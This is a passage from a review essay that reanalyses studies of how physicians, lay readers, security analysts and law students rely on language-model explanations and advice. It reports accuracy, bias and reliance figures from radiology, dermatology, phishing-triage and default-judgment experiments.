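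That evidence is weak in both cases. The p-value of 0.032 is one of 15 in the same table. In a simpler comparison in the paper, two-sided explanations had an advantage of 7.3 percentage points over answers alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

The claim is better supported as a warning about one-sided explanations. When the answer was wrong, readers of one-sided explanations had 73% higher odds of accepting it than readers of two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Readers of raw traces had 40% higher odds than readers of two-sided explanations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.139). Here too, the simpler analysis gives a less certain result, because its interval for the difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations includes zero.

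A hospital may still want readers who are more reluctant to accept answers, depending on how often the system is right. Suppose it is right 95 times out of 100 and physicians behave like these school leavers. If they read raw traces instead of two-sided explanations, they would accept about eight more right answers and 0.4 more wrong ones per 100. Two-sided explanations would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 19 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. In the experiment, half of the answers were wrong, so two-sided explanations would have been better if accepting a wrong answer did any more harm than accepting a right one did good.

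A printed warning that the model is often wrong might shift the bias as much as the two-sided text did. Future experiments should include such a warning as a control, because the two-sided text also differed from the one-sided text in length and in the second model's task. DeepSeek V3 did not have to defend wrong answers in the two-sided condition, so its objections may have been more convincing when it could detect a mistake. Readers would then have benefited from a second opinion, to a degree that depended on how good the second model was at the problem.

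The results also varied with how much participants thought they knew. Before seeing each answer, they reported whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem.

| Reader's view of the problem | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
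| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

The percentages are the share of judgements that were correct. The study was designed for problems that readers could not solve. On those problems, raw traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations and had lower false trust (43.9% compared with 45.9%). Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for these readers, but they compare them mainly with summaries. Readers who thought they knew the answer did best without any explanation. Some cells have so few judgements that the differences may well be noise, especially one as small as two points.

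### Helpful explanations and correct judgements

After each judgement, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Condition | Rated helpful | Answers accepted (helpful / not) | Correct judgements (helpful / not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83.0% | 69.3% / 50.0% | 59.6% / 50.0% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 59.7% / 50.9% | 64.0% / 50.9% |
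| Summary | 64.0% | 77.3% / 25.0% | 57.0% / 58.3% |
| Raw trace | 56.5% | 86.7% / 35.6% | 55.8% / 66.7% |

Raw traces again got the lowest ratings, even though readers who saw them judged the answers as well as other readers did. One-sided explanations, which a different model wrote after DeepSeek R1 had answered, got the highest. They therefore did best on a question about how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer, although they had played no part in producing it. The rule-built traces in the rating study also got higher ratings than they deserved.

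For raw traces and summaries, helpfulness ratings mostly tracked acceptance. Readers accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Palod and colleagues interpret this as persuasion, with more convincing explanations making readers worse at detecting errors. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so their ratings may instead reflect that judgment, since someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to credit the reasoning behind it.

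Still, the answer was wrong somewhat more often when readers found a raw trace unhelpful. The published percentages imply error rates of about 56% for these traces and 45% for those that readers found helpful. Confusing or meandering reasoning may be a weak sign that the model is having difficulty with the question. A summary could remove that sign by turning such reasoning into a tidy paragraph. This would fit the lower sensitivity found with summaries in this study, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

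### Agreement with the verdict and confident tone

Sensitivity and bias also help interpret the experiment by Park and colleagues, first released in November 2025, in which 800 crowd workers looked for errors in a model's moral reasoning about a picture. The researchers also varied the verdict so that it matched the majority human opinion in the dataset in half of the cases.

| Reasoning | Flagged, verdict matches majority | Flagged, verdict does not match |
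|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The original version of the paper argues that people who endorse a verdict are far less likely to scrutinise the reasoning behind it. Workers flagged fewer errors when the verdict matched the majority, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. For missing steps, sensitivity calculated from these percentages is 1.25 when the verdict matches and 0.56 when it does not. For contradictions, the values are about 1.9 and 1.5. Workers seem to have been at least as good at finding flaws in the reasoning when they probably shared the verdict. They were more inclined to report an error, whether or not there was one, when they disliked the verdict.

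These values are rough because the 4% represents about four people. Some of the supposed false alarms may also have been reasonable, because a reader who thinks a verdict is plainly wrong has reason to suspect the argument for it. The revised version of the paper is worded more carefully and states that the findings do not show that agreement makes readers pay less attention.

The same distinction matters for tone, since workers reported fewer errors in confident arguments than in neutral ones. GPT-4 made the arguments sound confident with phrases such as "without doubt" and also wrote hedged versions with words such as "might". Workers flagged errors most often in the hedged versions (50.4%), but average trust was only slightly lower (2.56 out of 7).

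Park and colleagues report a significant effect of confident tone from a regression that allows for differences between scenarios. A rough calculation from the percentages alone gives p ≈ 0.13 for confident versus neutral wording, which could be chance, and p ≈ 0.02 for confident versus hedged wording, which is harder to attribute to chance. Part of the effect may be a change in bias, with readers raising fewer false alarms. But the researchers' chart shows the largest drop for missing steps, which suggests some real loss of sensitivity. A table of flags on sound and flawed arguments for each tone would show how much each contributes.

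Readers who can't check an argument might ask a second model to do it. Park and colleagues tried this with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and missing steps were again the hardest errors to find. The instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction to the checking model | Missing steps found | Sound arguments flagged | Sensitivity (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
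| Look for listed types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Look for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

The model found the most missing steps (90%) when given the most specific instruction, but mainly because it flagged more overall. A user who saw only that detection rate would choose the wrong checker.

### When the reasoning appears and how sure it sounds

Some chat applications show reasoning with the answer, and others hide it behind a button. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether this matters. They divided 68 people into three groups. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay that depended on the length of the reasoning, and the third saw it only after clicking a button.

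Each participant judged six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning was correct for three answers and flawed for the other three. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

| Version | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer |
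|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 89% | 3.92 |
| Delayed | 95% | 3.91 |
| On demand | 88% | 4.03 |
| Model expresses certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 |
| Model expresses doubt | 84% | 3.75 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |

Timing had no significant effect. With 22 or 23 people in each group, this is weak evidence that timing makes no difference. A rough interval for the gap in acceptance between delayed and on-demand reasoning runs from −2 to 16 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many people in the on-demand group clicked the button. If few did, much of that group saw no reasoning, so the study was largely comparing reasoning with no reasoning there.

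One sentence about the model's certainty changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point difference between correct and flawed reasoning. The researchers attached the sentence to correct and flawed reasoning equally often, so it carried no information and its whole effect was a change in bias. In a real product, a statement of certainty could improve sensitivity if it reflected how often the model was right, but readers cannot tell whether it does.

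The drop in acceptance for flawed reasoning suggests that readers were paying attention, but it is less clear whether it improved their decisions. In the published example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California and then concludes, correctly, that the city is not on the West Coast. A reader who rejected this answer because of the reasoning would have been wrong. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the 86% who accepted answers with flawed reasoning made the better decision, and scepticism lowered accuracy. Participants noticed such mismatches, and some wrote that they became warier even when the final answer seemed right. It is sensible to become warier of the system as a whole after seeing these mismatches, but that wariness is a poor way to judge whether a particular answer is correct.

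Sun and colleagues chose questions that needed no specialist knowledge, and most people know where Miami is, so many participants could have ignored the reasoning. Palod and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. Timing might matter more on a difficult question, where a reader has to decide whether to read a long explanation at all. One participant wrote that seeing the reasoning increased their confidence on topics they knew little about, which are also the topics where readers are least able to notice a mistake.

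Expressed certainty clearly affected trust in this study, but confident wording did not change it in the experiment on moral reasoning. The designs may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues put the model's certainty in a separate sentence and showed every participant all three versions, which made the contrast easy to notice. Park and colleagues spread the confident words through the argument and showed each worker only one version. People who use a single chatbot mostly see one tone, so Park and colleagues' design is closer to ordinary use. A developer who adds an explicit confidence statement to each answer would create conditions more like those in Sun and colleagues' study.

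## Physicians decide with an explanation in view

The school leavers who judged exam answers knew too little to check the explanations. Physicians can check an explanation against their own training, and researchers can mark the physicians' diagnoses as right or wrong. In the following experiments, physicians made decisions with a model's advice on screen, and some of that advice was wrong.

### One set of scans, three kinds of advice

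Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of picking one of the quiz's options. They worked either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which the researchers assigned at random:

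- **Bare diagnosis.** One diagnosis, with at most a short rationale.
- **Ranked list.** Five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, with a brief comment on each.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** One diagnosis with a detailed argument for it.

The researchers left GPT-4's errors in. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct as well as the diagnosis.

| Advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
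|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than radiologists without help. They also outperformed the group shown only a diagnosis by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the group shown a list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

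The last column supports this only in comparison with the list. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed wrong advice in 34 of 120 decisions with a bare diagnosis (28%) and in 28 of 92 with step-by-step reasoning (30%). Since the two groups rejected errors about as often, the step-by-step group's lead must come from following correct advice slightly more often and having more correct advice to follow.

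After the last case, the radiologists rated how helpful the advice had been, and the ratings were similar in all three groups. A researcher with only those ratings would have concluded that the format made no difference and missed that the radiologists given the list format accepted most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

### Better reasoning or better advice?

GPT-4 wrote a fresh answer for each format, so the three groups did not always get the same diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues print one case in full. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years had pain and inflammation in that eye, and scans showed masses in the eye socket and liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step answer named metastatic melanoma of the eye. The bare diagnosis was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma. The ranked list started with metastatic carcinoma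 and did not include melanoma, so radiologists who read it had worse advice about this patient.

A rough calculation shows how much the accuracy of the advice could matter. Suppose radiologists used all three formats in the same way, and were right 90% of the time when GPT-4's first diagnosis was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The step-by-step group would then average 78%, 3 points above the bare-diagnosis group and 9 above the list group. Its actual leads were 7.2 and 9.7 points, so on these assumptions more accurate advice explains less than half of the lead over a bare diagnosis and nearly all of the lead over the list.

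The 30% is a guess, and the calculation slightly underrates the list. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second, where a careful reader could have found it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five discourages readers from thinking of diagnoses outside it, which may be true but doesn't explain why readers stuck with the first item when the second was correct.

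The researchers tried to remove the effect of accuracy in two ways, and the results conflict. In a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were still 66% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). They then kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without help, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. These percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases.

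Step-by-step reasoning may have done better because its prompt produced better diagnoses, which would explain why its advantage disappeared once the diagnoses were equally good. Spitzer and colleagues reply that the restriction removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The scores suggest they may be right. Participants who saw the list followed most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, so they would hardly have averaged 95.8% if it had been wrong about even one of the eight patients. GPT-4 was probably right in all eight cases in each format, so these cases can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

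The experiment is therefore decent evidence that radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step answers, but weak evidence about why. To find out why, researchers would have to give the same diagnosis for each patient, right or wrong, in every format and vary only the explanation. Other evidence makes it less likely that step-by-step explanations generally help physicians catch a model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians did better with a model's list of diagnoses, but biased answers removed much of that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

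The radiology figures for following wrong advice may overstate deference. A radiologist counted as following the advice if her diagnosis matched GPT-4's, but she gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so a match could mean that she would have made the same mistake alone. Many radiologists might write "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman with the eye mass without any help. The control group's answers could show how common this was. If unaided radiologists gave the list's wrong diagnoses 40% of the time, a figure of 63% to 80% would be much weaker evidence of deference.

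### Counting only the decisions that advice can change

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the answer a person gives alone with her final answer after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

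Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The advice came from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers the question and cites the passages it used. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer with its citations, marked whether each cited passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original answer.

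Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The published totals imply the following counts for the 736 decisions:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
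| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

The first two rows give a relative AI reliance of 64.3% (110 of 171), and the next two give a relative self-reliance of 64.6% (31 of 48). Neither measure uses the other 517 decisions, because in those the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong. Oddly, in the row with six decisions, the physicians had the right answer, saw CORA agree with them and then changed to a wrong one. They may have misread the citations or clicked the wrong option, or the paper's totals may contain a small error.

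The table also shows why the physicians' first answer matters. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a traditional view that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. By that measure, the physicians over-relied on 66% of CORA's errors. But in most of those decisions, they were already wrong before they saw the advice. Among physicians whose first answer was right, the figure is 35%.

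Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so a second look could explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain much, because physicians who were correcting themselves should also have made some corrections when CORA was wrong. All 110 corrections occurred when CORA was right, and none occurred in the 44 cases where both CORA and the physician's first answer were wrong.

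Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for this kind of count. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, so the two share about 18% of their variance. Even an accurate report of reliance would not show whether the reliance was appropriate. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone can trust a system highly because its answers match her own, whether or not those answers are right.

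### Did the citations cause the switching?

Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by how the physician had rated the citations.

| Physician's rating | Switched to CORA's correct answer | Kept her own correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw a supportive citation were much more willing to switch answers, whether CORA was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, most of the difference is a change in bias. With a supportive citation, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

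The danger of showing physicians more citations they find supportive appears only when the researchers separate CORA's errors from its correct answers. This is the clearest example so far of a problem that ratings can hide, because judging whether a passage supports an answer is close to judging whether an explanation is plausible. Final answers were right 87.7% of the time when physicians saw support and 65.5% of the time when they did not, so on average the judgement looks like a good guide. Researchers who stopped at these averages would have recommended showing more such citations.

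These results don't show whether supportive citations made the physicians switch, because nobody assigned such citations at random and every physician saw citations with every question. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously and switched for the same reason, and the passages themselves may have contributed little. Her confidence could also have affected both her rating and her decision to switch. A physician who guessed correctly is easy to persuade, and she may also be quick to accept a citation.

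The questions also differ. A wrong answer that a passage appears to support is probably more plausible in itself than one without such a passage. One question in the study, for instance, required the physician to distinguish two types of rosacea. Both the wrong answer and a passage about the wrong type could fit much of the patient's description, so the answer might have tempted her even without a citation.

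Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was correct, and repeated the instruction at each rating. They also hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook would not sway the ratings. These steps reduce the overlap between the two judgements but cannot remove it. In their discussion, they claim that displaying citations made wrong answers look grounded. The design cannot establish that cause, and they acknowledge in their list of limitations that the findings are observational. The findings also depend on only 48 decisions, and the 35% has an interval from 17% to 53%.

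Experiments that vary the explanation make a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues refer to one in which citations raised non-experts' trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked them at random. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off with explanations that use examples. People who saw examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without (40.0%).

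Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle whether citations cause physicians to give up correct answers. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only share its topic, or contradict it, or with no passage. If physicians gave up correct answers more often after seeing a passage that only shared the answer's topic than after seeing none, the citation would be the cause.

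### Was switching a mistake?

The physicians made more errors by not adopting CORA's correct advice (61) than by adopting its wrong advice (17), although the paper's title refers to false reliance. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so copying its every answer would have scored higher than the 82.6% the physicians achieved with its help. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists.

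The same holds for the decisions where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. When the physician saw a supportive citation, CORA was right in 121 of 144 such cases (84%), so changing her answer was reasonable, even though it sometimes led to a wrong answer. When she saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67%), but she usually kept her own answer.

Guo and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance for being binary. It scores each decision by its outcome, but a physician can only act on how likely the advice is to be right. A physician who is 60% sure of her answer and knows that the system is right 87% of the time should often switch to the system's answer when the two differ. She will then sometimes abandon a correct answer, which lowers her relative self-reliance.

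The study does not show that physicians should copy the model. It used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, and CORA would probably do worse on the rest. The questions were exam-style, with a list of options, and no patient was harmed by a wrong answer. On a ward, an error that comes from following bad advice may also be harder to catch than a physician's own, because the next person to read the notes will be reassured by the cited passage. Still, a hospital that tried only to reduce overreliance could easily lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

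### Clinicians and lay readers

In August 2026, several outlets reported that explanations mislead lay people but not physicians (for example, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). The study they covered appeared that month in *Nature Medicine*. Orson Xu led it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main figures in an earlier preprint version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), match those in the news. This study is separate from the earlier ones whose first authors are also called Xu.

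In the lay part of the study, 623 participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier made the predictions and was right about ten of the 12. One group saw only the prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

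| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. In every row, the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain, so the explanations seem to have changed how much people followed the AI without helping them choose when to follow it. Losses exceed gains partly because lay people, who were right about 70% of the time without help, had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

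The written explanation still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. Based on the table, it would stay ahead as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats all errors alike, even though calling a melanoma harmless is far worse than sending someone to a doctor about a harmless mole.

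The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with no options to choose from. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues call them resilient. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the MIT news report on the study, one of the researchers says this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

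That may be right, but the experiment barely tested it. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most about 11 points, compared with around 70 for the lay group. About half of the physicians also saw the AI's prediction before giving any answer. By a rough calculation, the whole study included only about 20 decisions in which a physician gave a correct unaided answer and then saw a wrong prediction. Accuracy also doesn't capture a common form of deference. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change.

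Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the physicians' task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right (p = 0.037). This label also fails to separate deference from difficulty, because someone who ignored the AI completely but could not diagnose the two or three patients it got wrong would count as deferential. Students know less dermatology, so more of them would be labelled deferential even if they followed the AI no more often than the physicians did.

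Physicians' accuracy rose least with the written explanation (17.7 points) and most with the prediction alone (25.8), although the difference could be chance (p = 0.27). Their confidence rose significantly only with the heat map and the written explanation. The written explanation would therefore have scored better than the prediction alone on a confidence questionnaire, even though it did not improve accuracy more. It did help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanation, compared with 0.08 without AI.

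### Experience and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. When experts' own answers are correct, experience reduces this bias but does not remove it. The dermatology physicians in the CORA study gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

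| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a paragraph of reasoning would have helped or hurt. Its results still make it unlikely that physicians are generally immune to bad advice. The skin study's result was probably more reassuring because its physicians rarely knew the answer.

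Physicians' deference to the AI also depends on when they see its prediction. In the skin study, showing the AI's prediction first did not change final accuracy, but with written explanations it raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. But Spitzer and colleagues cite an older trial in which early suggestions improved family doctors' diagnoses and late ones hardly helped.

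Researchers can measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance only if participants first answer without help, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with more than one step. If writing down an answer makes physicians more attached to it, these studies will underestimate how often they would follow wrong advice shown from the start. Researchers could check by asking only half of the physicians for a first answer and comparing how often each half ends up with the model's wrong diagnosis.

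Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had taken an AI literacy course.

Hospitals could also change how the advice appears, for instance by adding a warning. Researchers who test such a change need to report its effects on right and wrong recommendations separately. A warning that made physicians less willing to follow any recommendation might look harmless in a trial where half the advice is wrong. But like the two-sided explanations, it could do more harm than good in a hospital where the system is usually right. A useful change has to raise relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance by much.

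## Analysts judge explanations in fraud, security and finance

Researchers have tested language-model explanations on physicians far more often than on analysts or lawyers. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, a July 2026 review, lists a controlled study of fraud reviewers and a test of whether they notice invented reasons as still to be done. There seems to be no comparable study of intelligence analysts. The strongest recent evidence comes from one security experiment and one legal experiment, and the best fraud experiments predate ChatGPT.

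Evidence from live financial work is mostly analyst feedback. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags bank accounts used to launder money. Analysts reported that charts of each factor's contribution were slow to interpret, and that short summaries by a language model helped them form a first hypothesis faster. There was no controlled test, so we don't know whether those hypotheses were right.

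Analysts' work differs from medical work in ways that affect how researchers can study it. Analysts often make a decision in a minute or two. Missing a fraud costs a company a very different amount from blocking a genuine customer, and the company can estimate both. The correct answer may come late or never, because a company usually learns of a missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, and may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine. Experts are also scarce. A large online retailer's fraud experiments had three participants because only three analysts were available.

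### Wrong verdicts in a phishing queue

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. They also check emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that classifies these emails and gives a short rationale. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the design is the strongest of any study in this section. The participants were 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 real emails. Expert graders had already established which emails were malicious. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

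- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order.
- **Aware** (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first. They also saw its verdict on each email and could open a file with its rationale.
- **Blind** (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

Participants' pay depended on their speed and accuracy. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless email, because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms.

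The agent had made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, one attack that the agent had supposedly missed and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. For example, analysts saw a fake Microsoft 365 message with the verdict "not malicious" and a rationale that the agent had written for a genuine message.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer |
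|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called an email malicious, analysts decided much as they would have without it, so the abstract is correct that they did not rubber-stamp these verdicts. The problem was with the agent's harmless verdicts, which analysts were more likely to accept whether the agent was right or wrong. Sensitivity calculated from the last two rows is about 1.2 for the Aware group and 1.3 for the Control group, so the main change was in bias.

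For every 20 emails that the agent called harmless, 19 of them correctly, the Aware group raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more attacks. Analysts were therefore better off with the agent unless a missed attack costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm. The experiment's scoring assumed a ratio of four, but in a real company, one successful phishing email could easily cost more than 14 wasted investigations.

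Bono argues that analysts should not review emails that the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product works this way. But analysts in the Aware group still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, and nobody would catch those attacks if the product hid the emails.

The experiment can't show how much the rationale contributed, because no group saw the verdict alone. Analysts also had to open a file to read the rationale, while the verdict was on the main screen. The order of the emails differed between the two groups in the table as well. After the first five emails, the Aware group saw almost only harmless ones, which could by itself have made them less suspicious. A comparison with the Blind group would remove this difference, but the published results on agreement compare the Aware group only with the Control group.

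### What analysts ask for at work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a security company sent to GPT-4 over ten months. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did, and in 22% they asked GPT-4 to write or edit text. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

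Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. That may be true, but GPT-4 was also poorly placed to give a verdict, because it had no access to the company's security systems and analysts could not give it confidential data. Analysts probably knew this. GPT-4's explanations of commands also often included suspicious behaviour, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

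The study recorded neither ratings nor correct answers, so it shows what analysts use explanations for but not whether the explanations help them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents that gives some reason for caution. Summaries that a model wrote without human help often left out critical details or added errors.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people, none of them professional security analysts, checked emails or network traffic with a language model's help. They accepted the model's suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not the suggestions were correct. An analyst who knows the usual signs of an attack might pay less attention to tone.

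### Legal reasoning and court files

Courts have recorded more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations and now tell lawyers to check AI-assisted filings carefully. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers can't judge how much checking is enough, because there is little research on how often legal AI fails, how serious the failures are, or how easily a lawyer could notice them.

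*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that evidence for one task. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but must first check the paperwork. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

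Trained annotators had reviewed each case three times, and the majority view served as the correct answer. The court's own decisions would have been a poor substitute, because an audit of 188 judgments the court had granted found major defects in 4% of them.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took 26% less time. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points, although these differences could be due to chance. The dermatology physicians, by contrast, scored lower with CORA's help than CORA did alone. The legal task may suit people better because a reader can check a quoted date against a court file in seconds.

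One requirement is that the creditor asks for no more money than in the original complaint. Students' accuracy on this requirement barely changed with the assistant, from 90% to 91%, but the published figures imply that they missed only 1 of 18 defects instead of 7, while wrongly rejecting about five more valid requests. Catching these defects could matter a great deal to a debtor whom a court would otherwise order to pay too much. Worledge and colleagues caution that the change comes from only one or two court cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones.

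No group saw recommendations without quotations, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation either. The students also had ten minutes per case and a checklist, which may have helped the unassisted group perform better than real court staff.

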